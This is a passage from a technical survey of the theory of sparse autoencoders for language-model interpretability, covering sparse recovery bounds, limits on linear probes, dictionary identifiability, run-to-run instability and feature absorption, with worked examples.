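The matrix thus roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, even though it maps some dense ones to zero. If $\delta_{2k}<1$, the argument about differences shows that $k$-sparse codes are unique. The constant also limits how much noise in the activation can change the code, because two $k$-sparse codes at distance 1 have activations at least $\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}$ apart. This bound is 0.9 at $\delta_{2k}=0.19$ but only 0.1 at $\delta_{2k}=0.99$, where a small error in the activation can become an error ten times larger in the code. Peng and colleagues included the left-hand inequality in their version of the hypothesis, with $\gamma=\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}$.

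### Finding the code

Knowing that the code is unique does not provide a way to find it. Trying every set of 100 features out of a million would take about $10^{442}$ attempts. Candes and Tao therefore studied basis pursuit, which chooses, among all codes that reproduce the activation, the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. For the text with tennis at strength 2, this sum is $|2+t|+2|t|$, which is smallest at $t=0$ and so selects $(2,0,0)$. Standard software can solve this problem efficiently, and Candes and Tao proved that the answer is the true code under a condition somewhat stricter than $\delta_{2k}<1$. The L1 penalty in an SAE's loss is the same sum, but an SAE's encoder does not solve a new minimisation problem for each input.

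The early guarantees covered only codes much sparser than those the method could recover in experiments. With random directions and half as many dimensions as features, the theorem covered codes in which at most 0.023% of the features were active. In numerical experiments at the same ratio, the method recovered the code exactly until about 17% were active.

For a particular dictionary, it is usually impractical to find out whether a guarantee applies. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved that computing the spark or the best restricted isometry constants is NP-hard, so nobody has an algorithm that does it quickly for every large matrix. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine $\mu$ between any two directions, is easy to compute but proves much less. If strengths are at most 1, each active feature disturbs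 another feature's dot product by at most $\mu$, so the total error is at most $k\mu$. But $\mu$ cannot be arbitrarily small when many directions share a space. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, gives

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}.$$

For the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the smallest possible $\mu$ is about 0.02. Keeping $k\mu$ below 1 would require fewer than 49 active latents, but those SAEs used 80 to 320. No dictionary of that shape could pass the coherence test with that many active latents, though it might still allow recovery.

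### How many dimensions each kind of decoder needs

Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for a decoder to read $m$ features when at most $k$ are active. They compared decoders of any kind with linear ones, which multiply the activation by a fixed matrix $\mathbf{B}^{\top}$ whose rows are probe vectors. Linear accessibility, in their sense, requires a $\mathbf{B}$ such that

$$\|\mathbf{B}^{\top}\mathbf{F}\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{a}\|_\infty<\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } k\text{-sparse } \mathbf{a} \text{ with entries between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

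The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest error on any one feature. The answers are

$$n = O\!\left(k\log\frac{m}{k}\right)\ \text{(non-linear)}, \qquad n=\Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right)\ \text{(linear)}.$$

The first formula is a classical result that gives enough dimensions for basis pursuit to recover every $k$-sparse code exactly, given a suitable $\mathbf{F}$. The second is a lower bound, proved by Garg and colleagues, on the dimensions a linear decoder needs, up to a constant that depends on $\varepsilon$. They also proved that on the order of $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough for a linear decoder. In both cases the required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with $m$, so for a fixed $k$ the number of features can grow exponentially with the width of the layer.

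*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. With the constants dropped, the non-linear formula gives about 920 dimensions and the linear one about 20,000. A typical layer width of 4,096 lies between the two. On these figures, a layer of that width could hold every feature as a direction and a non-linear decoder could read them all, but no linear decoder could do so reliably.

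Both figures are rough, especially the second. In synthetic tests, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery changed sharply at about twice $k\ln(m/k)$, which would raise 920 to about 1,840, still well below 4,096. The linear lower bound holds only if $\varepsilon > k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{m}$, which is about 2.2 here. A decoder that always answered zero would never be wrong by more than 1, so the theorem doesn't cover this example. For an error of ½, it starts to apply at 20 million features, where the two formulas give about 1,200 and 26,500 dimensions. Even 20,000 dimensions might not be enough for a million features. With constants included, Garg and colleagues' construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions at an error of ½, which is more than one per feature.

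### Where the square comes from

Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, positive or negative. If $k$ active features all shift a probe's output the same way, the error is about $k/\sqrt{n}$, so random directions need about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions to keep it below $\varepsilon$. Garg and colleagues prove, as follows, that no other arrangement of directions and probes does much better.

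1. Let $\mathbf{M}=\mathbf{B}^{\top}\mathbf{F}$. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the response of probe $i$ to feature $j$. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the rank of $\mathbf{M}$ is at most $n$.
2. Suppose one probe responds with a size above $\varepsilon/k$ to $2k$ features other than its own. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign. A text with exactly those $k$ features at full strength pushes the reading beyond $\varepsilon$, although the probe's own feature is absent. A valid decoder can therefore have no such probe.
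3. A theorem by Noga Alon states that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If $n$ is below the bound, every group of $m/(4k+1)$ features therefore contains at least one pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$.
4. Draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem shows that a graph with a line inside every group of that size must have many lines altogether, enough for some probe to respond strongly to $2k$ other features. Step 2 ruled this out, so $n$ cannot be below the bound.

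The argument holds whether or not a probe vector equals its feature direction. Garg and colleagues also extended it to probes with an offset and an increasing activation function such as a ReLU, for features that are either present or absent. A ReLU SAE encoder has this form, so essentially the same limit applies to it, even with perfect atoms.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Step 2 relies on a text that activates exactly the wrong features, and such texts may be rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, analysed one fixed set of active features with randomly drawn directions. The disturbances then partly cancel and grow with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. Without noise, reading each feature by the dot product with its own direction keeps all $m$ errors below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

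$$n \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. The requirement is now proportional to $k$. For a million features with 100 active, an error of ½ and a 1% chance of failure, it comes to about 15,300 dimensions, against 2.2 million for the construction that handles every combination.

A width of 4,096 is still too small in this example. With 100 random features active at strength 1, the disturbance to each reading has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096}\approx0.16$. About one in 1,500 absent features then reads above ½, giving roughly 690 false positives alongside the 100 true ones. With 25 active features, the standard deviation is half as large, and errors are so rare that all million readings are usually correct. Whether a linear decoder is good enough can therefore depend heavily on how many features are active, and nobody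 knows that number for a real model.

Even with 25 active features, the tennis reading in the worst case would be about 1.7 for a text with no tennis in it, if the active features were the 25 whose directions lie closest to tennis. The features active in a real text also aren't a random selection. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and can have similar directions. Their overlap may help a decoder on ordinary texts but cause errors on an unusual phrase such as "Christmas in July".

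### A straight boundary that bends

The clock face shows how a linear probe can fail on a feature that has a direction. Let a text count as "about tennis" if its tennis strength exceeds ½. In terms of the strengths this is a linear rule, since the boundary is the flat plane $a_T=½$. Consider three texts, with strengths again in the order tennis, French, arithmetic:

| Text | Code | Activation (right, up) | About tennis? |
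|---|---|---|---|
| French text, some tennis | $(1,2,0)$ | $(1.73,\ 0)$ | yes |
| Arithmetic text, some tennis | $(1,0,2)$ | $(-1.73,\ 0)$ | yes |
| Text with none of the three | $(0,0,0)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | no |

The third activation lies halfway between the other two. A linear probe's reading at a midpoint is the average of its readings at the two ends, so any probe that outputs "yes" for the first two texts also outputs "yes" for the third, and no linear probe can classify all three correctly. If at most two features are active at once, the true boundary in activation space is an upside-down V, with its corner halfway up the tennis arrow and its arms pointing towards four and eight o'clock.

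A simple non-linear decoder makes no mistakes here. It multiplies each of the three dot products by ⅔, then subtracts the smallest result from all three. For the first text, the dot products 0, 1.5 and −1.5 become 0, 1 and −1, and subtracting −1 gives the true code $(1,2,0)$. The decoder succeeds because it compares the dot products with one another, which a separate threshold for each feature cannot do.

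The failure can also go undetected on the training texts. Suppose they never combine tennis with arithmetic. A probe at right angles to the French direction can produce the reading $a_T-a_A$, where $a_A$ is the strength of arithmetic, and with a threshold of ½ it classifies every training text correctly. On the arithmetic text with some tennis, its reading is −1, so it wrongly classifies the text as having no tennis. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a similar example with three features in two dimensions, where linear classifiers that fit the training combinations can fail on a held-out combination.

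A failed linear probe is thus evidence against linear accessibility, for that feature and those texts, but it does not refute linear representation.

### Sparsity, spread and actual use

These results assume that at most $k$ features are active and that all the others are exactly zero. Vompa cites later work by Candès showing that if $\delta_{2k}<\sqrt2-1$, small errors in the activation lead to proportionately small errors in the code, so small departures from the assumption need not matter. But many faint features can add up. The sum of a million features with random directions, each with a strength of 0.001, would typically be as long as one feature at full strength.

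The guarantees also need well-spread directions, and there is some evidence that learned dictionaries are less well spread than random ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined 40 matrices from released models, 24 of them SAE decoders. They computed the average squared interference under the best linear readout and compared it with the theoretical minimum for a matrix of that shape. Random matrices came within 0.05% of the minimum, while the released ones exceeded it by 0.6% to 20%. The released matrices could also handle 4 to 40 fewer active features than random ones before, in the worst case, at least one feature became impossible to recover with any linear rule. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the model had learned. The evidence is indirect,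 since an SAE's atoms may not be the network's feature directions, and an excess of a few per cent in average interference is small.

Linear probes can still work when feature directions are crowded, however. Garg and colleagues constructed a dictionary in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel, and the probes work because each is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. Such arrangements need longer vectors, and a long probe vector amplifies noise.

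None of this shows that trained networks use any sparse code. The theorems establish that suitable matrices exist, but gradient descent might never find one. There is also reason to expect networks to stay within the linear limit, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step only if a linear function can read it. If they do, a failed probe is stronger evidence against linear representation than the clock face suggests. But Vompa cites a proof that transformers can decode sparse codes iteratively over several layers, which would let them use features that no single linear step can read. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative, and it is unknown how much they use this ability.

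## Why many sparse codes fit the same activations

An SAE has to learn both the feature directions (the dictionary) and their strengths in each activation (the sparse code). Several sparse codes may fit the same activation under one dictionary, and several dictionaries may fit all the activations equally well. A code or dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to trivial changes, such as reordering the features. If the dictionary is not identifiable, even an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly can miss the true directions.

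### Mixing the features

Without a limit on sparsity, activations never determine the dictionary. Let $\mathbf{M}$ be any invertible matrix with one row and one column for each feature. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out,

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{F}\mathbf{a} = (\mathbf{F}\mathbf{M})(\mathbf{M}^{-1}\mathbf{a}),$$

so the dictionary $\mathbf{F}\mathbf{M}$, with the codes $\mathbf{M}^{-1}\mathbf{a}$, reproduces every activation exactly.

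For example, let tennis have the direction $(1,0)$ and French the direction $(0,1)$. Mixing them can give the atoms $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, left unscaled for simplicity. A text with tennis at strength 2 has the activation $(2,0)$, which is the sum of the two mixed atoms, so the mixed dictionary needs two active atoms where the true dictionary needs one. But a French text about tennis, with both strengths at 1, has the activation $(1,1)$, which takes one atom in the mixed dictionary and two in the true one. If all the texts were like the second one, the mixed dictionary would be sparser.

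Sparsity can therefore identify the true dictionary only if the data contain enough different combinations of features. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), Hillar and Sommer proved a precise version of this. Suppose $\mathbf{M}^{-1}$ turns every code with at most $k$ active features into another such code, where $k$ is smaller than the number of features. Then $\mathbf{M}$ can only reorder and rescale the features, which doesn't matter for interpretation.

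### What the uniqueness theorems require

Mixing is one way to build a rival dictionary. When there are more features than dimensions, a rival can also use a code for each activation that is unrelated to the original code. A uniqueness theorem therefore has to rule out every other dictionary of the same size, with every possible choice of sparse codes.

If each text has only one active feature, every activation lies along one of the $m$ true directions, and a rival that uses one atom at a time must have an atom on the same line. Two true features can't share an atom, because their directions would then be parallel. The rival therefore needs $m$ different atoms, and if it has only $m$, they are the true directions.

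When two features are active at a time, the activations from texts about tennis and French fill a plane, and so do those from texts about tennis and arithmetic. For each plane, a rival dictionary must have two atoms that span it. The two planes meet in a single line, the tennis direction. Comparing overlapping planes in this way determines the individual atoms. The general proof also matches each set of $k$ true features to a set of $k$ atoms with the same span.

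Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, gave the first general result. As Hillar and Sommer list them, its conditions are:

- Both dictionaries have a spark above $2k$, so that codes with $k$ active features are unique.
- Every code, in the true dictionary and in the rival, has exactly $k$ active features.
- Every possible set of $k$ features occurs, in at least $k+1$ activations.
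- The strengths vary enough that $k+1$ codes with the same active features span $k$ dimensions, while $k+1$ codes with different active features span $k+1$.

Some of these conditions concern the rival, which a researcher has no way to check in advance. Hillar and Sommer removed them, requiring only that the rival have the same size and use at most $k$ atoms at a time. If the strengths are random, $k+1$ activations for each set of $k$ features are still enough, which comes to

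$$N = (k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

activations. When these conditions hold, any method that reconstructs the data exactly with $m$ atoms and at most $k$ active must have found the true dictionary.

Small examples can meet these conditions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generated activations from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. There are 560 possible sets of three features, so the formula requires 2,240 activations, and they used 50,000. When a TopK SAE had the correct $k$ and number of latents, its learned atoms had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true directions. A ReLU SAE reached only 0.63.

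For a million features with 100 active, however, the formula gives about $10^{444}$ activations, and most sets of 100 features never occur together in any text. The formula is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so a language model's dictionary might still be unique, but these theorems cannot guarantee it. They also assume exact reconstruction and compare only dictionaries with the same $m$ and $k$, and nobody knows either value for a real model.

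### Dictionaries of other sizes

Peng and colleagues extended uniqueness to rivals of other sizes. Their first theorem starts from a true dictionary of $M$ atoms, of which at most $K$ are active on any input, and assumes that the data are rich. This means that every set of $K$ features occurs and that the strengths of those features do not all lie in a finite number of smaller subspaces. For tennis and French, the pairs of strengths must not all lie on a few lines through the origin. The true dictionary and any rival must also satisfy the lower restricted isometry property, which makes their sparse codes unique. The theorem then rules out every rival that reproduces all the activations exactly and

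- has the same size $M$ and the same maximum $K$,
- uses fewer than $K$ atoms on every input, whatever its size, or
- has fewer than $M$ atoms and uses fewer than $2K$ on every input.

A dictionary with even one atom fewer than the true one must therefore use at least twice as many atoms on some input.

The doubling occurs even in two dimensions. Suppose the feature directions are $(1,0)$ for tennis, $(0,1)$ for French and $(0.71, 0.71)$, halfway between them, for arithmetic, and each text has one active feature. A rival code can omit the arithmetic atom and reconstruct the activations of arithmetic texts from equal parts of tennis and French. This code has two atoms instead of three, but it uses two atoms instead of one for each arithmetic text.

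The same example shows why the data must combine features in varied ratios. Suppose the network stores only tennis and French, but they always have equal strength when they occur together. The activations then lie on the same three rays as before, and the three-atom dictionary fits them with one active atom each, treating "French tennis" as a separate feature. We cannot tell from the activations alone whether the network stores two features or three. If the two strengths occurred in every ratio, the activations would fill the whole quarter-plane between tennis and French, and the three-atom dictionary could no longer fit them with one active atom each.

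The proof pairs each true direction with a different atom. Peng and colleagues show that the rival can rebuild each true direction from a few of its own atoms, and they link the direction to those atoms. If the rival always uses fewer than $2K$ atoms, every small group of true directions is linked to at least as many atoms as it has directions. They then extend this to groups of any size. By Hall's marriage theorem, a classical result about such pairings, each true direction can be paired with a different linked atom, so the rival has at least $M$ atoms.

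The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that use $K$ or more atoms. One can add an atom that never becomes active, provided it points far enough from the others, and less trivial additions may also be possible. A researcher who does not know $M$ cannot tell whether an SAE is too small or too large.

### Parents and children

Features that form a hierarchy break the richness condition. Every text about tennis is also about sport, so tennis never occurs without its parent. Write $a_P$ and $a_C$ for the strengths of parent and child, and $\mathbf{f}_P$ and $\mathbf{f}_C$ for their directions. For any $\lambda\ge 0$,

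$$a_P\,\mathbf{f}_P + a_C\,\mathbf{f}_C = (a_P+\lambda a_C)\,\mathbf{f}_P + a_C\,(\mathbf{f}_C-\lambda\mathbf{f}_P).$$

The right-hand side keeps the parent's direction, tilts the child's away from it, and increases the parent's strength to compensate. Peng and colleagues use this identity to show that the directions are not unique even when the pattern of activity is.

Take sport as $(1,0)$ and tennis as $(0,1)$, and consider a text with sport at strength 2 and tennis at strength 1:

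| $\lambda$ | Sport term | Tennis term | Activation | Angle between tennis atom and true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2\times(1,0)$ | $1\times(0,1)$ | $(2,1)$ | 0° |
| 1 | $3\times(1,0)$ | $1\times(-1,1)$ | $(2,1)$ | 45° |
| 2 | $4\times(1,0)$ | $1\times(-2,1)$ | $(2,1)$ | 63° |

On a football text with sport at strength 2, all three dictionaries give $2\times(1,0)$ and leave the tennis atom inactive. They reconstruct every text equally well, with the same number of active atoms, and each atom is active on exactly the same texts. Neither reconstruction nor L0 can decide between them. (If tennis is never stronger than sport, $\lambda$ can also be negative, and the sport atom may then fall silent on tennis texts, which researchers call feature absorption.)

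Whether the SAE has "found" tennis therefore depends on the metric. If recovery requires a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, the dictionaries with $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=2$ fail, because their tennis atoms reach only 0.71 and 0.45. A metric that compares the texts on which an atom is active would count tennis as found in all three dictionaries. For hierarchical data, Peng and colleagues prove only that a good enough dictionary recovers the pattern of activity. The direction still matters for steering, because adding the atom $(-2,1)$ to an activation raises tennis by 1 but lowers sport by 2.

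### One dictionary, several codes

Even if every training run learned the same dictionary, the codes could differ. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this by constructing a dictionary with four atoms in one plane:

$$\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0),\quad \mathbf{d}_2=(0,1),\quad \mathbf{d}_3=\frac{(1,\kappa)}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}},\quad \mathbf{d}_4=\frac{(\kappa,1)}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}},$$

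where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. With $\kappa=0.5$, the activation $(1,1)$ is $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$, but it is also $0.745\,\mathbf{d}_3+0.745\,\mathbf{d}_4$. One encoder could always use the first pair of atoms and another the second. Both would reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly with at most two active atoms, yet their codes would have no active atom in common. A researcher who compared only the dictionaries would conclude that the two SAEs were identical.

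The restricted isometry property would exclude such a dictionary, but nobody can check it for every set of atoms. Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets that occur in the data. They pool the active atoms from the codes of two random inputs and ask whether the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every code that uses only those atoms. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this approximate version and reconstruct almost every input with a small error, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of the atoms. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem still needs varied data, with no two atoms that always occur together. While checking the proof in the proof assistant Lean, they found that their original assumption about the variety of strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

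To measure the property, they compute a score for a set $S$ of atoms of length 1. It is equal to

$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\neq j}(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)^2 ,$$

where the sum runs over ordered pairs of atoms in $S$. The score is 0 for perpendicular atoms and 1.32 for the four atoms above. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. Because the score averages over the set, it can miss one bad combination that violates the property.

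Nelson and colleagues then changed the standard TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the latents that are largest in absolute value, so strengths can be negative. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds the score to the loss as a penalty. The iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code five times. The team trained each variant with several random seeds, on synthetic data with 4,096 random directions and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. In the table below, dictionary agreement is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms. Code agreement is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

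| SAE | Synthetic: dictionary | Synthetic: codes | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the synthetic data, the full set of changes makes the SAE almost perfectly reproducible. The comparison disadvantages TopK because the true strengths in this data can be negative, and an SAE with non-negative latents would need two opposite atoms for each feature. The AbsTopK result shows that the encoder matters. When Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoder and searched for the best code under the same learned dictionaries, code agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.91.

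The results on Pythia are mixed. AbsTopK raises code agreement from 0.40 to 0.63, so about 31 of the 40 active latents coincide instead of 23. The penalty lowers the score from 0.18 to 0.11, close to that of random directions, but agreement also falls. The five-step encoder has the lowest reconstruction error of the four and also the lowest agreement. On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty helps, and the iSAE has the most stable codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimizer causes most of the remaining instability. But a method that works on synthetic data could fail on real activations in the same way if they were not sparse sums of directions.

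### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of instability. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed that set the initial weights differed. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximise overall similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

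Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest equivalent in a second SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it. Overlap fell when the dictionary had more latents or more were active at once, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activation space rather than giving a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

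Other measurements are more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents contributed much less to the reconstruction than the stable ones and mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Song and colleagues report an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched atoms of TopK SAEs on language-model activations and argue that high consistency is attainable. Many latents could still be unshared, since the average would also be 0.80 if 60% of the atoms matched at 0.98 and 40% at 0.53.

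The number of active latents strongly affects whether separate training runs learn the same latents. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs at each of three settings on Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. With 64 latents active, 64% of latents were stable, meaning they had a match in both other runs. With 128 active, 56% were stable, and with 256, only 3%. No dictionary in 512 dimensions can guarantee unique codes with more than 256 active features, so the last setting is at the theoretical limit. The limit may not be what caused the drop, however, because almost 80% of the latents at that setting were rarely or never active. Even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

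Lim and colleagues found that atoms with close neighbours in the same dictionary were more likely to reappear in other runs. They had expected isolated atoms to be the most stable, because every run would have to find them. The matches for atoms with close neighbours were mostly genuine, since matched latents tended to be active on the same tokens.

### Why runs disagree

If two dictionaries disagree, at least one of them is not the true one, but a true one may still exist. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which an SAE trained on part of the data must converge to the same features as one trained on all of it. Both runs must have the same objective, enough data and an optimizer that approaches the best solution, and the features must be identifiable. If the two runs disagree, at least one of these conditions has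 failed.

Limited training data explains some of the disagreement between SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already good at the smaller size. But more training does not remove all of the disagreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the optimizer, because the SAE loss has many local minima and different runs can settle in different ones.

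A synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues shows that SAE training runs can disagree even when the hypothesis is true. They built activations from 100 feature directions in 32 dimensions, adding up 8 at a time. Eighty of the directions were generic and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The atoms for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs and matched the true directions poorly, although the runs largely agreed on the plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3 and the uniqueness theorems do not apply. Gerasimov and colleagues could still partly recover the 20 directions by clustering examples in which only one unstable latent was active, so the data did hold some information about them.

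The unstable latents of GPT-2 rarely reappear individually from run to run, but together they span much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that different runs produce different atoms within the same region, but they acknowledge that it does not prove this for every unstable latent.

The same pattern could appear if the hypothesis is false. If the network places the days of the week on a circle, an SAE can cover the circle with a few atoms, and each run may put them at different points. The individual atoms would then be unstable, but they would lie in the same plane every time. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different seeds may lead to different ways of "linearizing" a non-linear feature. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to check whether the activations in the shared plane lie along separate rays, as they would for sparse directions,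 or around a ring, as they would for a circle.

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition and to report how stable they are across seeds. This advice is sensible whether or not true directions exist, because a claim about a single latent may not hold after the SAE is retrained.

### Why runs agree

Song and colleagues propose using agreement between runs as a substitute for recovery on real models. In their synthetic test, agreement and recovery rose together during training and ended at similar values. But the SAEs in that test had as many latents as there were true features, and they generated the data from a sparse dictionary. We can't be certain that either condition holds for a language model.

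Runs can also give the same result because they share a bias. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Suppose that the features for tennis and French are independent and equally variable, with directions 60 degrees apart. PCA returns one direction halfway between them and another 60 degrees from each. It returns the same two directions on new data of the same kind, even though neither matches a feature.

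Similarities in how SAEs are trained can be a less obvious reason that their features match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They think this probably explains why other researchers matched features so successfully between SAEs on neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each kept the data order fixed across runs. Lim and colleagues say this probably makes the latents easier to match.

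Stability also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, with about 60 latents active, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of the latents in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were stable, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs. But the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%. Their greater stability could mean that they find more of the true features, or that the L1 penalty pushes every run towards the same wrong ones.

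Agreement between seeds is still some evidence of structure in the network, because the method does not guarantee it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. This makes it likely that stable latents reflect something the network learned, but it does not show that each one is a single feature. If every seed merges "French" and "tennis" into one latent, training more SAEs with the same loss will not reveal the mistake.

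## How the training objective and the optimizer choose

If every training run merges "French" and "tennis" into one latent, the merged solution may have a lower loss than the true one, or training may stop before it reaches the true one. Researchers who know the true directions can tell these explanations apart by building an SAE by hand from those directions and comparing its loss with the trained SAE's loss on the same data.

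If the trained SAE has a lower loss than the correct solution, the objective favors a wrong answer, and a better optimizer would only find that answer more reliably. If the trained SAE has a higher loss, the optimizer failed to find the better solution. If the losses are equal, the data and the objective don't determine which solution training reaches. That depends on the training procedure's implicit bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

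Comparing the losses of the trained and hand-built SAEs is fair only if both have the same number of latents and the same L0 or penalty. The hand-built SAE also needs a good encoder, because a poor one can raise its loss even when its atoms are perfect. If the trained SAE has the higher loss, the objective could still be at fault, because a third solution, also wrong, could have a lower loss than the true one. Researchers can check for this by starting training at the true directions and seeing whether the SAE moves away from them.

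### Why absorption pays

Every text about collies is also about dogs, so a code that uses the true directions needs two active latents on a collie text. Feature absorption reduces this to one by adding the dog direction to the collie atom. Suppose dog has the direction $(1,0)$ and collie $(0,1)$, each has strength 1 when present, and a quarter of dog texts are about collies. The averages below are over all dog texts.

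| Dictionary | Code for a collie text | Code for another dog text | Average L0 | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1.25 | 1.25λ |
| Absorbed: $(1,0)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$ | 0 and 1.41 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.10λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every text exactly, so training favours the wrong one because its penalty is lower. The two are related by the parent–child identity, with the child's atom tilted towards its parent. The encoder can easily produce the wrong dictionary's code by giving the dog latent the vector $(1,-1)$, which makes the latent 1 on other dog texts and 0 on collie texts. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, in a family of SAEs ranging from no absorption to full absorption, reconstruction stays perfect while the sparsity loss falls steadily as absorption increases.

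The resulting latent has unexplained gaps. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give the example of a latent that seems to track US cities but does not activate on New York or Detroit, where latents for those cities activate instead.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they let only a fixed number of latents, k, activate on each input. If the "collie" latent absorbs "dog", another latent can activate in place of the "dog" latent, which lowers the reconstruction error whenever the input has more than k active features.

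### Too few latents

Absorption requires each of the two features to have its own latent. Chanin and colleagues describe a different error, feature hedging, in SAEs with fewer latents than the data has features. Ideally, such an SAE would represent some features exactly and ignore the rest. But if the features are correlated, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing part of a missing feature into a latent that represents another feature.

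The smallest case has one latent and two perpendicular features, a parent and a child that never occurs without it. Let the latent have length 1 and point at an angle $\theta$ from the parent's direction towards the child's, and let the SAE use this vector both to read the activation and to rebuild it. With both strengths at 1, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when only the parent is present and $1-\sin 2\theta$ when both are. In one of Chanin and colleagues' examples, 30% of inputs contain only the parent and 10% contain both, so the expected error is

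$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

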